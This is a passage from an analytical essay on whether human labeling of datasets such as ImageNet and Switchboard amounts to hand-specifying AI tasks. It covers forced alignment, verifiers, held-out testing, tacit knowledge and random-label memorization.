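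ImageNet also relied on machine selection. A photograph that no search engine returned for "Burmese cat" could not enter the dataset, however clearly it showed one. Search engines narrowed billions of online pictures to about 10,000 per synset, and workers removed the nine in ten that were wrong. TinyImages, a dataset from 2008, was also made by sending WordNet's words to search engines, but without workers to check the images. Its makers kept whatever came back, and only 10 to 25 percent of the images were clean. The competition's organizers considered it less suitable for evaluating algorithms for this reason.

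### The thousand classes of the competition

The competition used only 1,000 of ImageNet's synsets. In 2010, the first year, the organizers drew synsets at random and then removed obscure ones by hand. They also made sure that no class was an ancestor of another. If "dog" and "husky" were both classes, a picture of a husky would have two correct labels.

The list changed twice more. In 2011 the organizers introduced a task in which a system also had to draw a box around the object, and they changed 321 classes. They removed "New Zealand beach", for example, because a beach has no clear boundary. In 2012 they replaced another 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, and they kept the list unchanged after that. AlexNet won on this list, in which 120 of the 1,000 classes were dog breeds.

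A list with 120 kinds of tree would have tested fine distinctions equally well, and the winning network would have learned something different. A critical history of ImageNet in the magazine Logic argues that people need to uncover such choices and accidents to understand why AI systems work in the partial way they do. The list of classes is a form of human input that no individual label records, because a few organizers chose it for the whole task at once. Premise 3 of the labeling argument mentions only the standard that people supply case by case, so it leaves out part of what people specified.

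The organizers also decided that each image would have exactly one correct label. A photograph of a beagle on a sofa might count only as "beagle". This mattered less because a system could make five guesses, so it could also name the sofa and still be marked correct. For the test, the organizers collected 100,000 new images by the same procedure and kept the labels secret.

In 2013 the organizers added a competition that needed many more answers, because systems had to find every object from 200 classes in each picture. To penalize a system for reporting a horse where there was none, the organizers had to know which objects were absent as well as which were present. For 400,000 images, that meant 80 million answers. They saved most of the work by asking general questions first. If a worker said that there was no animal in a picture, nobody had to ask about cats or horses.

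### Transcribing telephone calls

Deep networks overtook older speech recognizers on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations that was almost twenty years old by then. Texas Instruments collected it in 1990 and 1991 with DARPA funding. *Switchboard-1 Release 2* (Godfrey and Holliman, 1993) gives its length as about 260 hours, though other counts run from 240 to just over 300. When a volunteer called in, a computer picked one of 70 topics, phoned a second volunteer and recorded the two sides of the conversation separately. Most volunteers got five dollars per call.

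According to *SWITCHBOARD*, the Linguistic Data Consortium's user manual for the corpus, court reporters typed about half of the transcripts and temporary staff at Texas Instruments typed the rest. They followed instructions written for the project, which covered details that ordinary spelling rules do not. Transcribers wrote down broken-off words, such as "Te-" when a caller began to say "Texas" and changed her mind. They put laughter and background noise in square brackets and marked where both callers spoke at once. A program then checked the formatting, and people reviewed each transcript twice more.

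These instructions partly determined what counted as a correct transcript. If the instructions had excluded false starts, a recognizer that skipped "Te-" would have been right instead of wrong. A transcript is still much less arbitrary than a list of a thousand classes, because most English speakers would agree on nearly all of the words.

In the late 1990s, ISIP, a speech research group at Mississippi State University, corrected the Switchboard transcripts by hand. This took 20 hours of work per hour of speech and reduced errors from over 7 percent of words to under 1 percent. At that rate, 260 hours of speech would take 5,200 hours of work, about the same as the rough estimate for the competition's training images.

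Researchers later found that much of this care was unnecessary for training. *The Fisher Corpus* (Cieri, Miller and Walker, 2004) describes a collection of 16,454 calls totaling 2,742 hours. Careful transcription would have taken 20 hours of work per hour for each of the two speakers, or more than 100,000 hours. The transcribers instead went through each recording once and ignored punctuation, capital letters and most noises, which took six hours of work per hour of speech. In early experiments, recognizers trained on these quick transcripts did as well as those trained on careful ones. The workers Baidu paid to transcribe test clips for comparison with Deep Speech 2 worked at a similar speed, taking about 27 seconds for a typical five-second clip.

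### From transcripts to a label for every frame

Transcripts do not give timings, but the networks that Hinton and colleagues reviewed in 2012 needed a target for every frame. At a hundred frames per second, 260 hours of speech contain more than 90 million frames, too many for people to label by hand. *Insights into Spoken Language Gleaned from Phonetic Transcription of the Switchboard Corpus* (Greenberg, Hollenback and Ellis, 1996) reports on a project to write down the actual speech sounds in Switchboard, which had covered only a portion of the recordings after five months.

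The older recognizer supplied the targets through a procedure called forced alignment:

1. It looks up each word of the transcript in the pronunciation dictionary and links the states of all the phonemes into one chain.
2. For each frame, it calculates how well the sound fits each state in the chain.
3. It considers every way of moving through the chain from start to end, without skipping a state or going back, and finds the most probable one.
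4. It labels each frame with the state that this path occupies at that moment.

The alignment is "forced" because the transcript fixes the words, and the recognizer only has to work out the timing. Take a recording with four frames and a chain of two states, A and B:

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Fit with B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

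The path has to begin in A and end in B, so the change can come after the first, second or third frame. If every change is equally likely beforehand, the three paths score as follows:

- After frame 1: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.20
- After frame 2: 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.30
- After frame 3: 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.13

The second path scores best, so the frames get the labels A, A, B, B. Switchboard came with word timings that a recognizer had produced in a similar way. In one call about air pollution, "air" starts 3.92 seconds into the recording and "quality" starts at 4.12.

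A frame label from forced alignment is only partly a human label. People typed about three million words for Switchboard, and an older recognizer used its hand-built phonemes, dictionary and states to turn them into tens of millions of targets. The deep networks of 2012 were therefore trained on that recognizer's output. Here the labeling argument's conclusion is almost literally true, since hand-built knowledge about speech went into the training targets. Premise 1 fits this case less well, because much of that knowledge came from the recognizer's design and not from the people who labeled the recordings.

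Deep Speech 2 uses a loss called connectionist temporal classification, which adds up the probabilities of all three paths instead of choosing one, so it needs no frame labels. To apply it to the table, we can now treat A and B as letters and the numbers as the network's outputs, and ignore the blank symbol. The total probability of the transcript "AB" is then 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.13, or about 0.63. Training raises this total, no matter which timing the increase comes from.

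Forced alignment labels frame 2 as A, so its target is 1 for A and 0 for B. The newer loss weights each possible timing by its probability. Timings in which the change from A to B comes after frame 2 or frame 3 make up about 68 percent of the total probability. Frame 2 is A in all of them, so its target is about 0.68 for A and 0.32 for B. The loss computes these targets from the transcript and the network's current outputs, and they move closer to 0 or 1 as the network learns.

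The older recognizer remained in use for a time. Amodei and colleagues note that some earlier networks with this loss first had to train on frame labels from forced alignment. Baidu's team skipped this step when training Deep Speech 2, and used the words people had said as the training targets. Deep Speech 2 is therefore a better example for premise 1 than the networks of 2012.

### Recordings that already had a text

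Many of those words, however, did not come from transcribers. LibriSpeech, one of Baidu's sources, has about 1,000 hours of speech from LibriVox, a project in which volunteers read books aloud. OpenSLR, the site that distributes LibriSpeech, credits Vassil Panayotov and Daniel Povey with preparing the recordings, which meant cutting them into pieces and aligning them with the text. They used an existing speech recognizer to match the sound with the words and filter the results, so nobody had to transcribe the recordings by hand.

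This is a case of weak supervision. Every example still requires human skill, because a reader has to know how to pronounce "though" and "tough". But the volunteers were reading for listeners, not to tell a computer what to output, so it would be an exaggeration to say that they specified a speech recognition task by hand.

Baidu's English training set combined several kinds of recording:

| Source | Kind of speech | Hours |
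|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | read | 80 |
| Switchboard | conversation | 300 |
| Fisher | conversation | 2,000 |
| LibriSpeech | read | 960 |
| Baidu, first set | read | 5,000 |
| Baidu, second set | mixed | 3,600 |

Read speech makes up 6,040 hours, or just over half of the total. The text existed before the recordings, so the labeling consisted of reading it aloud. Switchboard and Fisher, for which people listened to conversations and typed what they heard, account for 2,300 hours, or 19 percent.

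The last 3,600 hours began as long recordings, some more than an hour, with unreliable transcripts. Amodei and colleagues used an already trained network to align each transcript with its recording, then cut the recordings at silences into clips of about seven seconds. They paid people to transcribe several thousand of these clips correctly, and compared the results with the existing transcripts to train a small classifier to recognize bad ones, using clues such as the network's loss on the clip and the number of words. Discarding the clips it rejected reduced the transcripts' error rate from 17 to 5 percent and kept more than half of the data. At seven seconds each, 3,600 hours are about 1.9 million clips, so the classifier sorted hundreds of clips that nobody checked for each one that a person transcribed to train it.

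Premise 1 is thus more accurate for vision than for speech. People voted on ImageNet's images one at a time to create data for training and testing vision systems. The words in the speech data all came from people, but more than half of Baidu's hours of speech needed no transcriber, and software did much of the work of turning text and sound into training examples.

These savings depend on having texts to start from. Bambara, a language of Mali, has many speakers but little written material, and Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal (2025) measured how much work it takes to transcribe. Ten native speakers spent a month correcting draft transcripts from a speech recognizer for 53 hours of recordings. Even with the drafts, accurately transcribing one hour of speech took 30 hours of work in the laboratory and 36 in the field.

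## Whether a label is a verifier

By the time training began, the voters and transcribers had finished, leaving a file of answers. Premise 2 of the labeling argument is that engineers scored every candidate network against those answers. In one sense this is obviously true, since AlexNet won its competition by agreeing with the labels more often than its rivals did. But a list of answers may be a much weaker standard than the rules of a game, which apply even to games that nobody has played yet. If so, labels did less for vision than the rules did for chess and Go.

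### Correct answers and scores

Sutton and Barto's textbook distinguishes two kinds of feedback. Instructive feedback gives the correct answer, whatever the learner did. Evaluative feedback measures how good the learner's answer was but doesn't show whether another would have been better. Supervised learning uses instructive feedback, while reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards, uses evaluative feedback.

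Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, give the example of someone walking around with a mobile phone to find good reception. The signal strength on the screen evaluates the place where she is standing but doesn't show which way to go, so she has to keep trying places. In the supervised version, someone would tell her where reception is best in a number of example locations. Barto and Dietterich also explain that speech recognition suits the supervised approach because people do it easily but cannot say how, so they can supply examples of correct behavior but no rule. Few people can supply the right move in master-level chess, but people can still score an attempt.

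A verifier is a procedure that scores any proposed answer to a task, including answers to new cases. Whether something is a verifier depends on how many cases it covers, while whether feedback is instructive or evaluative depends on what the learner receives in a single case. A label may therefore be excellent feedback about the photograph it describes even if a large collection of labels makes a poor verifier.

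### "Dog" compared with "wrong"

Suppose a network gives a photograph probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for horse, and the label is "dog". The loss is −ln(0.2), or 1.61. With this loss, training pushes each class's score up or down in proportion to its target minus its predicted probability.

Now suppose a checker replaces the label. The network answers "cat", and the checker returns only "wrong". This rules out cat, but leaves only the network's own estimates for dividing the probability between dog and horse. Those estimates are two to one, so the best available targets are 0.67 for dog and 0.33 for horse.

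| | Cat | Dog | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's output | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Target, given the label "dog" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correction | −0.7 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Target, given only "wrong" | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Correction | −0.7 | +0.47 | +0.23 |

Both corrections lower the score for cat by the same amount, but the checker's correction also raises the score for horse, another wrong answer. If each score moved by exactly the amount in the table, the label's correction would bring dog to 0.50 and leave horse at about 0.10, while the checker's would bring dog to 0.40 and horse to 0.16.

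The gap between the information in a label and the information in a rejected guess widens with the number of classes. If 1,000 classes are equally likely, learning that one guess is wrong conveys log₂(1000/999), or about 0.0014 bits, while the label conveys about 10 bits. A program that tried the classes one by one on the same photograph would need about 500 guesses on average to find the right one.

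Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024), in *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification*, studied how many more mistakes a learner can make over a whole task when it is told only "right" or "wrong" instead of the correct label. An adversary presents the hardest examples it can, one at a time, but some rule from a known set must fit all the labels. With *k* possible labels, the best learner told only "right" or "wrong" makes at most on the order of *k* times as many mistakes as the best learner told the label. For every *k*, there are tasks where the gap is that large. With two labels there is no gap, because "wrong" means the other label is correct.

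These are worst cases, and a partly trained network guesses far better than chance. A yes-or-no answer conveys the most information, one bit, when the guess has an even chance of being right. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *One-bit Supervision for Image Classification*, tried this kind of feedback on ImageNet. They trained one network with 128,000 labels, and another with 30,000 labels and a yes-or-no answer to one guess on each of 977,000 other images. Both networks also learned from unlabeled images, through a method that trains two versions of a network to agree with each other.

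When Hu and colleagues used only the correct guesses, the second network did worse than the first, partly because the correctly guessed images tended to be easy. It did 2.24 percentage points better when they also used the wrong guesses, by pushing the probability of the excluded class to zero. They counted the two sets of feedback as equal, at about 1.28 million bits each, although they acknowledge that a question about a single class yields less than one bit.

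Yes-or-no answers are also quicker to collect. Hu and colleagues timed three people, who took 2.72 seconds on average to judge whether a network's answer was right. Choosing one of the 1,000 classes takes about a minute. At those speeds, the 128,000 labels would take about 2,130 hours and the mixture about 1,240. ImageNet's own workers had answered similar questions about pictures from search engines. In the experiment, however, a program answered the 977,000 questions by looking up ImageNet's labels.

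Anyone with an answer key can build a checker from it, but rebuilding the key from a checker takes many guesses. Barto and Dietterich make the same point about whole tasks. An engineer can convert any supervised task into a reinforcement learning task by using the loss to define a reward, but in general there is no way to do the reverse.

A label is therefore a complete verifier for its own photograph, since it gives a score for any output a network might produce. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026) argues in *The New Associationism* that labels matter because they can be used to evaluate a system's current performance and thereby guide its improvement. He calls the signal "evaluative feedback", which is confusing next to Sutton and Barto's terms, but he describes the same mechanism. He is interested in what different kinds of learning have in common. On his account, targets that a program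 takes from raw text, or from its own later estimates in a game of chess, serve the same function as labels from people.

Rothschild's argument supports premise 2 because it treats scoring as the essential function of a label, but it gives no reason to think the scores must come from people. He also warns that almost any learning problem has an evaluative signal in some trivial sense, and that the signal must be precise and tractable enough to drive learning. The same warning applies to premise 2. Engineers obviously scored their networks by some standard, so the premise is only interesting if labels were an unusually good one.

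### Wei's verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives a list of what makes a standard good. He starts from the observation that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid quickly. His verifier's law holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He names five conditions, which ImageNet's labels meet to different degrees:

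1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is. ImageNet meets this condition only in part. Workers agreed about cats more than about Burmese cats, and the team settled disagreements by counting votes. After that, every network faced the same answers, so researchers could agree on a score even if they disagreed about a picture.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds at most. A computer compares an answer with a stored label almost instantly. Even without the label, the people in Hu and colleagues' test needed less than three seconds.
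3. It is possible to check many solutions at once. Stored labels make the biggest difference here. At 2.72 seconds each, a person would need about 970 hours to check a network's answers to all 1.28 million training photographs, and training goes through the photographs many times.
4. The result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution. Early checks found 99.7 percent of ImageNet's labels correct, though they would have missed pictures that fit two classes equally well.
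5. It is easy to rank many solutions to a single problem. A label does not do this. If a photograph shows a husky, "malamute" and "toaster" are equally wrong. Wei notes that most benchmarks fail this condition, but that averaging right and wrong answers over many examples still gives a continuous score. Training gets one from a single photograph by using probabilities. In the example above, raising dog from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the loss from 1.61 to 1.20.

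Wei adds that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some of the work in advance. Competition math problems are hard, but anyone with the answer key can check a final answer immediately. A labeled dataset fits this description closely. ImageNet's builders organized years of labor so that checking an answer afterwards would take almost no effort. The labeling argument is likewise that the human work went into the evaluation.

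But verification explains less than the law implies. The systems with hand-built features that lost to AlexNet had the same labels, so the task was equally verifiable for them. Easy verification may have been necessary for AlexNet's success, but it cannot explain why the other systems lost.

Andrej Karpathy, who compared labeling with programming in 2017, drew a similar distinction in *Verifiability* (2025). He writes that in the 1980s the best predictor of whether computers would take over a task was whether people could specify an algorithm for it, as they could for bookkeeping. For neural networks, he writes, the best predictor is whether a program can practice the task, which requires being able to start again, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each one. He concludes that the new kind of software "easily automates what you can verify".

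Karpathy writes that people produce these programs "by specifying objectives", and his first example of an objective is classification accuracy. So people still specify what counts as success, though they no longer specify the program. This qualifies his contrast between specification and verification in the same passage, which seems to place labels with verification and so to count against calling them a specification.

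A network can practice, in Karpathy's sense, on a labeled photograph because it can try to label the photograph any number of times and a program can score each attempt. It can't practice on an unlabeled photograph, which provides no automatic reward. He writes that tasks without verification have to rely on luck in generalizing or on "weaker means like imitation". Training on labels is partly practice and partly imitation, because the automatic score measures how well the network reproduces answers that people gave.

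### New photographs and new games

The main objection to treating labels as a verifier is that they can check a network's answers only on the examples people have labeled. If a network names the object in an unlabeled photograph, nothing in ImageNet's 14 million images determines whether the name is right.

The rules of Go have no such limit. Under the Chinese rules, a program can score a finished game by counting each player's stones and the empty points they surround, adding a fixed number of points for White, who moved second, and comparing the totals. The same few lines of code can score any new game, so a program can generate and score as many games as computing time allows, whereas each new photograph needs another human decision.

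Sutton (2001), in *Verification, The Key to AI*, argues that an AI system can build reliable knowledge only where it can check that knowledge without human help. Chess programs meet this condition because they evaluate a move by searching through what follows from it. But if someone enters "Birds have wings" into a large database of facts, the system has no way to check whether that is true, so people must detect and correct its errors.

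The essay does not discuss labeled data, but its principle is easy to apply there. A trained vision network cannot independently check whether a new photograph shows a Burmese cat, so people have to correct it by supplying more labels. By Sutton's 2001 standard, it resembles the database more than the chess program.

Wei also separates the two situations. AlphaEvolve, a Google system, generates solutions to a problem and keeps improving the ones that score well. One problem is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. A program can check that the small hexagons don't overlap and then measure the large one. It doesn't need an answer key, and nobody could have written one without already knowing the best arrangement. In traditional machine learning, Wei writes, people already know the training examples' labels, and the significant test is how a system does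 on unseen problems.

The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* calls the answers in such a dataset "privileged information" because they are available during training but not when someone uses the finished system. It describes both AlphaEvolve and training on a dataset as searches with a verifier. AlphaEvolve searches for a solution that passes the check, while training searches for a policy (a general way of answering) that passes on every training problem. But the post concedes that, strictly speaking, the true goal is always to solve a problem from outside the dataset, not the training problems themselves.

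The objection is sound, but the rules of Go provide limited feedback because they score only finished games, not individual moves. A program that loses after 200 moves receives one result, worth at most one bit, and has to work out which moves caused the loss. ImageNet's 1.28 million training labels hold up to 12.8 million bits, so a program would need the results of at least 12.8 million games to match that maximum. A program can also win despite bad moves if its opponent is weak.

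Game-playing programs often need a standard beyond the rules to choose a move before the game is over. As Sutton points out, Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, could not search to the end of the game and relied on a position-scoring function that people had tuned. The rules are therefore a verifier that covers every game but gives little detail, while a label gives a lot of detail about one case.

### Testing on held-out labels

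Researchers want a network that can do more than recite the training labels, and a defender of the labeling argument can reply that labels let them test for this. Suppose a program stores every training photograph with its label and guesses at random on anything else. It would have a perfect score on the training set, so researchers couldn't detect the problem with training labels alone. On new photographs, with five guesses among 1,000 classes, it would be right about 0.5 percent of the time, so researchers would detect the problem immediately with held-out labels, which they set aside and don't train on.

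Held-out labels work like an opinion poll. Barto and Dietterich define the goal of supervised learning as a low expected loss, which is the average loss over all possible inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. Nobody can compute that average because nobody has labels for all the inputs, but if the test inputs are a random sample, their average loss is a good estimate of it. If a network's true error rate is 16.4 percent, the figure AlexNet achieved in 2012, its error rate on 100,000 randomly sampled test photographs will typically be within about 0.12 percentage points of the true rate. AlexNet's lead of 9.8 points was about eighty times that margin.

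A good score on held-out labels is evidence of a network's general accuracy, but it doesn't show whether any particular answer is right. If a network with an error rate of 16.4 percent calls a new photograph a husky, someone still has to look at the picture to find out whether it is one. By contrast, a program that has just finished a game of Go can find out whether it won.

The estimate also holds only for photographs like those in the test set. ImageNet's photographs came from search engines, and each had one official label. If the test set contained no stop signs with tape on them, a high score would be no evidence about Brooks's example, however large the set was. The rules of Go, by contrast, apply equally well to unusual games and ordinary ones.

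In the strict sense, then, a set of labels is an answer key rather than a verifier. People can use it to check the cases it covers and to estimate how often a network is right on similar ones. For new photographs, the only verifier available in 2012 was a person looking at the picture, and the labels recorded what people had decided about some pictures. Labels are therefore a weaker standard than the rules of a game, but this, if anything, supports the labeling argument, because people can write down the rules of Go once, whereas they had to judge photographs one at a time for as long as researchers needed new cases.

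### Labels that train and labels that choose

Training keeps correcting a single network, so it isn't much like the contest between finished networks that Premise 2 suggests when it describes labels as scoring "every candidate network". Rothschild contrasts this kind of training, which scores individual examples, with methods that evaluate whole hypotheses. Every setting of the weights could be called a candidate, as Karpathy does in effect when he describes training as a search through possible programs. But the training program computes the loss only for the settings it passes through, and usually for a few examples at a time.

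Labels have a different role when researchers choose between finished networks. Researchers run each network on held-out photographs and compare the accuracies, and the networks receive no corrections. The labels now provide evaluative feedback, and the people who read the scores learn from it. Picking the best of 100 networks conveys at most log₂(100), or 6.6 bits, about the held-out labels, compared with up to 12.8 million bits in the training labels. This small amount of information can still have large consequences, as when one comparison on the 2012 test set persuaded most entrants to switch to deep convolutional networks the following year.

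Labels used to choose between networks have to stay out of training, and they become a less reliable guide the more they are used. If researchers compare 100 equally good networks on the same test set, the best score will be partly luck. If each score is typically off by 0.12 points, luck could add about 0.3 points to the best one, or less if the networks tend to fail on the same photographs. An advantage of that size is negligible beside AlexNet's lead but could decide a contest between similar networks, so it mattered that ImageNet's organizers kept the test labels secret.

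Training and evaluation also turn labels into scores by different rules. If the label is "dog", an output of 0.7 cat, 0.2 dog and 0.1 horse has a loss of 1.61 in training. In evaluation, the same output is an error if only the top answer counts, but correct if the system may make two guesses. ImageNet's organizers chose to allow five guesses, and that rule is not part of the labels.

Labels are also not the only standard during training. Barto and Dietterich explain that a system can have zero loss on the training examples and still do badly on new ones, especially if the labels contain errors or the examples are few. A common remedy is to add a complexity penalty to the loss, and this penalty does not depend on the labels. But researchers usually choose its weight by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the best accuracy on held-out labels.

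Speech researchers' pretraining without transcripts is a clearer exception. Even so, they judged whether it had helped by comparing the finished network's output with human transcripts, which determined the words it should have produced. Transcripts don't measure speed or memory use, though, and an engineer may reject the most accurate network because it is too slow for a phone.

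## Whether labeling counts as specifying by hand

A worker who accepted a photograph for "Burmese cat" gave an answer but no reasons. Under Premise 3 of the labeling argument, a million such answers count as a specification of the task. The argument's definition of hand-specification includes them because it covers people stating what they want by rule or by example. A critic can fairly object that a definition shouldn't settle the matter, so we also need to examine how far a set of examples can do what a rule does.

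### Rules and lists of decided cases

A rule gives a method for deciding any case. "A whole number is even if dividing it by 2 leaves no remainder" applies even to numbers that nobody has ever written down. A list of decided cases gives only answers, such as that 2 and 10 belong and 3 and 7 don't. This list fits the rule for even numbers, but it also fits the rule "its English name has three letters". The two rules give different answers for 1 and 4, and the list doesn't show which rule its author had in mind.

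*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) introduces the same problem in machine learning with an example about mangoes. A shopper wants to tell good mangoes from bad by color and softness, each on a scale from 0 to 1, so every mango is a point in a square. She knows the answer only for the mangoes she has eaten. A line across the square, with the good mangoes on one side, classifies all the others too, but many different lines can separate the mangoes she has eaten. Photographs allow many more possibilities. With 1,000 classes, ten new photographs can be labeled in 10³⁰ ways, all consistent with ImageNet's labels.

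A list of cases is an incomplete specification in a way that a rule is not, but nobody had a good rule for recognizing cats.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the standard account of why such rules are hard to write. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, began by observing that people know things they cannot tell. He could say that he knew how to ride a bicycle, but not how he kept his balance. In his later book *The Tacit Dimension*, he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell".

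Polanyi explained this by distinguishing what people attend to from what they rely on while attending to it. They can describe the first but are often unsure or unaware of the second. A worker labeling an image of a cat attends to the cat and relies on the ears, the outline and the texture of the fur. She may be unable to list these clues, or to explain how she weighs them when a sofa hides half the animal. She can still answer yes in a couple of seconds without a theory of what makes something a cat.

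This supports premise 3 in one respect. People can label examples using knowledge they could never have written into a program, so labeling can specify tasks that rule-writing cannot. But the labels don't include the worker's method, so the network has to learn its own, which may be quite different. The network that misclassified a stop sign with tape on it as a speed limit sign had presumably learned to recognize ordinary stop signs without relying on their redness as a person would.

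### Whose knowledge the labels contain

Brooks claimed that putting knowledge into labels is "just as much building knowledge in" as designing a color constancy stage. A defender of Sutton can reply that the bitter lesson applies more narrowly. Sutton warned against "building in how we think we think", and his examples are researchers who designed programs to work the way they believed their own minds worked. A label contains no such belief, because people with different theories of how they recognize stop signs, or with no theory, can all give the same image the label "stop sign".

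Built-in assumptions can also limit a program in ways that correct labels don't. Suppose a researcher builds a color constancy stage on the assumption that every scene has a single source of light. The program will then misjudge colors in a room lit by both a window and a lamp, however many photographs the researcher adds. If the researcher instead gives a photograph of that room a correct label, the network can learn any method that produces the right answer. Labels also don't complicate the training program, which runs the same way whether the classes are dogs or trees. Sutton's practical complaint that built-in knowledge makes methods worse at using computation therefore hardly applies to labels.

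Labels are harder to reconcile with his closing advice against agents that merely contain people's discoveries. ImageNet's labels record which pictures show Burmese cats and how breeders classify dogs, and people discovered or invented all of this before any network learned it. On this wider reading, labels put human knowledge into a system even though they contain no theory of vision.

In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, computational linguist Rogers (2026) examines the same ambiguity in large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human text. She reads Sutton's essay as being about the knowledge of the researchers who build a system, which leaves what she calls a giant loophole for handcrafted training resources. She argues that if depending on human knowledge is a weakness in the long run, depending on it through the data should be a weakness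 too. Rogers also quotes Sutton saying in a later interview that language models are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He then asked whether systems that learn from experience will eventually overtake them. So Sutton seems to accept that knowledge in the data counts, at least for language models.

Rogers points out that developers of language models select training data to raise scores on particular benchmarks. She compares this with the older practice of writing hundreds of patterns by hand, except that developers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern. Selecting data this way narrows the gap between labels and theories, because anyone who chooses examples to teach a pattern must already have the pattern in mind. An engineer who adds photographs of taped stop signs to fix a known failure is doing this, unlike the workers who voted on ImageNet's pictures.

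Brooks's equivalence therefore fails as a claim about the kind of knowledge, because labels record results without the method that a hand-built stage contains. His claim about quantity still has to be considered.

### How much the workers specified

The 2012 competition's training set had 1,281,167 images, according to *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). At just under ten bits each, their labels contain at most 12.8 million bits, or about 1.6 megabytes, which is less than the size of many phone photos.

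That limit assumes a free choice among 1,000 classes, but the class name came from the search query, and the worker added only a yes or a no. The formula that ImageNet's builders used to measure disagreement also gives the average information in one reliable answer, with *f* as the share of correct candidates. If about 10 percent are correct, each answer carries 0.47 bits on average, and the ten answers for each accepted picture carry 4.7 bits. Training did not use the nine rejected pictures, so one could also count only the yes, which carries −log₂(0.1), or 3.3 bits.

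| What is counted | Bits per training image | Total for the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice among 1,000 classes | 9.97 | 12.8 million bits (1.6 MB) |
| Yes or no on ten candidates | 4.69 | 6.0 million bits (0.75 MB) |
| The yes answers alone | 3.32 | 4.3 million bits (0.53 MB) |

These figures are rough because the share of correct results varied between categories. Several workers voted on each picture, but most of their votes repeated the same information and made it more reliable. The search engines' contribution was also partly human, because they relied heavily on text that people had written around the pictures for other reasons, which is a form of weak supervision.

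AlexNet had 60 million weights, about 47 for each training image. Stored at 32 bits each, they take up 240 megabytes, 150 times the upper limit for the labels, so the labels alone cannot have determined them all. The weights also depended on the random values at which training started and on the photographs. The training photographs come to about 344 gigabytes at the size Zhang and colleagues used, 299 by 299 pixels with three one-byte color values per pixel. A defender of general methods might conclude that people supplied almost nothing.

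The number of stored bits is a poor measure of knowledge. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the position of many weights but leaves the network's answers exactly the same. Much of the information in the weights therefore has no effect on what the network does. Most of the information in the pixels, such as the exact pattern of a carpet under a cat, is also irrelevant to the task.

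The information in a label also depends on what the network has already learned. At the start of training, a label provides about ten bits. If the network gives the right class a probability of 0.8, the label adds only −log₂(0.8), or 0.32 bits. Thousands of later labels may mostly confirm what the network learned from earlier ones.

Short rules can also contain a lot of knowledge. The mel formula used in the classical speech recognizer takes about twenty characters, or 160 bits of ordinary text, and it summarizes experiments on how people hear pitch. ImageNet's labels contain tens of thousands of times as many bits, but few people would say they contain that much more knowledge. So counting bits neither supports nor refutes Brooks's claim of "just as much".

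### Labels with nothing behind them

Random labels provide the clearest evidence that bits and knowledge differ. Zhang and colleagues took standard image datasets, replaced every training label with a random class, and trained the same kinds of network with the same settings they had used for the original labels. A random label from 1,000 equally likely classes carries the full ten bits but no information about the picture.

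The networks memorized them. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the common safeguards against memorization switched off. Guessing gives about 10 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 0.1 percent on ImageNet.

| Network and dataset | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
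| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers without convolution, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

Training took only slightly longer with random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can reproduce any set of answers to *n* examples of *d* numbers each. For ImageNet photographs at the size they used, this takes about 2.8 million weights, less than a twentieth of the number in AlexNet.

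This is a difficulty for premise 3. The random labels formed a standard, supplied case by case, and training scored the networks against it. But they specified no task beyond reproducing the list, and that would be true even if a person had written every label by hand. Labels specify a recognition task only when they follow some consistent pattern, which for ImageNet came from the workers' shared ability to recognize things. Premise 3 needs to include this condition, which the real datasets meet.

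In the columns for true labels, three networks learned the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels perfectly, but their accuracy on new photographs ranged from 52 to 86 percent. The labels did not fully determine how a network would classify new photographs, which also partly depended on the network's design. Some of that design, such as convolution, also reflects human knowledge, but that knowledge is not in the labels.

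Researchers don't fully understand what determines a trained network's outputs on new cases. The classical theory of learning guarantees that accuracy on the training set is a good guide to accuracy on new cases if a network can represent only a limited range of functions. Modern networks can fit almost any labels, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful. Sterkenburg and colleagues report that many newer explanations hold that training favors the simplest function that fits the data perfectly. They object that these explanations rely on properties of individual models, such as small weights, and that no theorem connects those properties with accuracy on new cases. Zhang and colleagues found a case in which the model with larger weights was more accurate. They fitted a simple model exactly to a set of handwritten digits, first using the raw pixels and then using a hand-designed transform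 of them. With the transform, the overall size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390, but the error rate on new digits fell from 1.2 to 0.6 percent.

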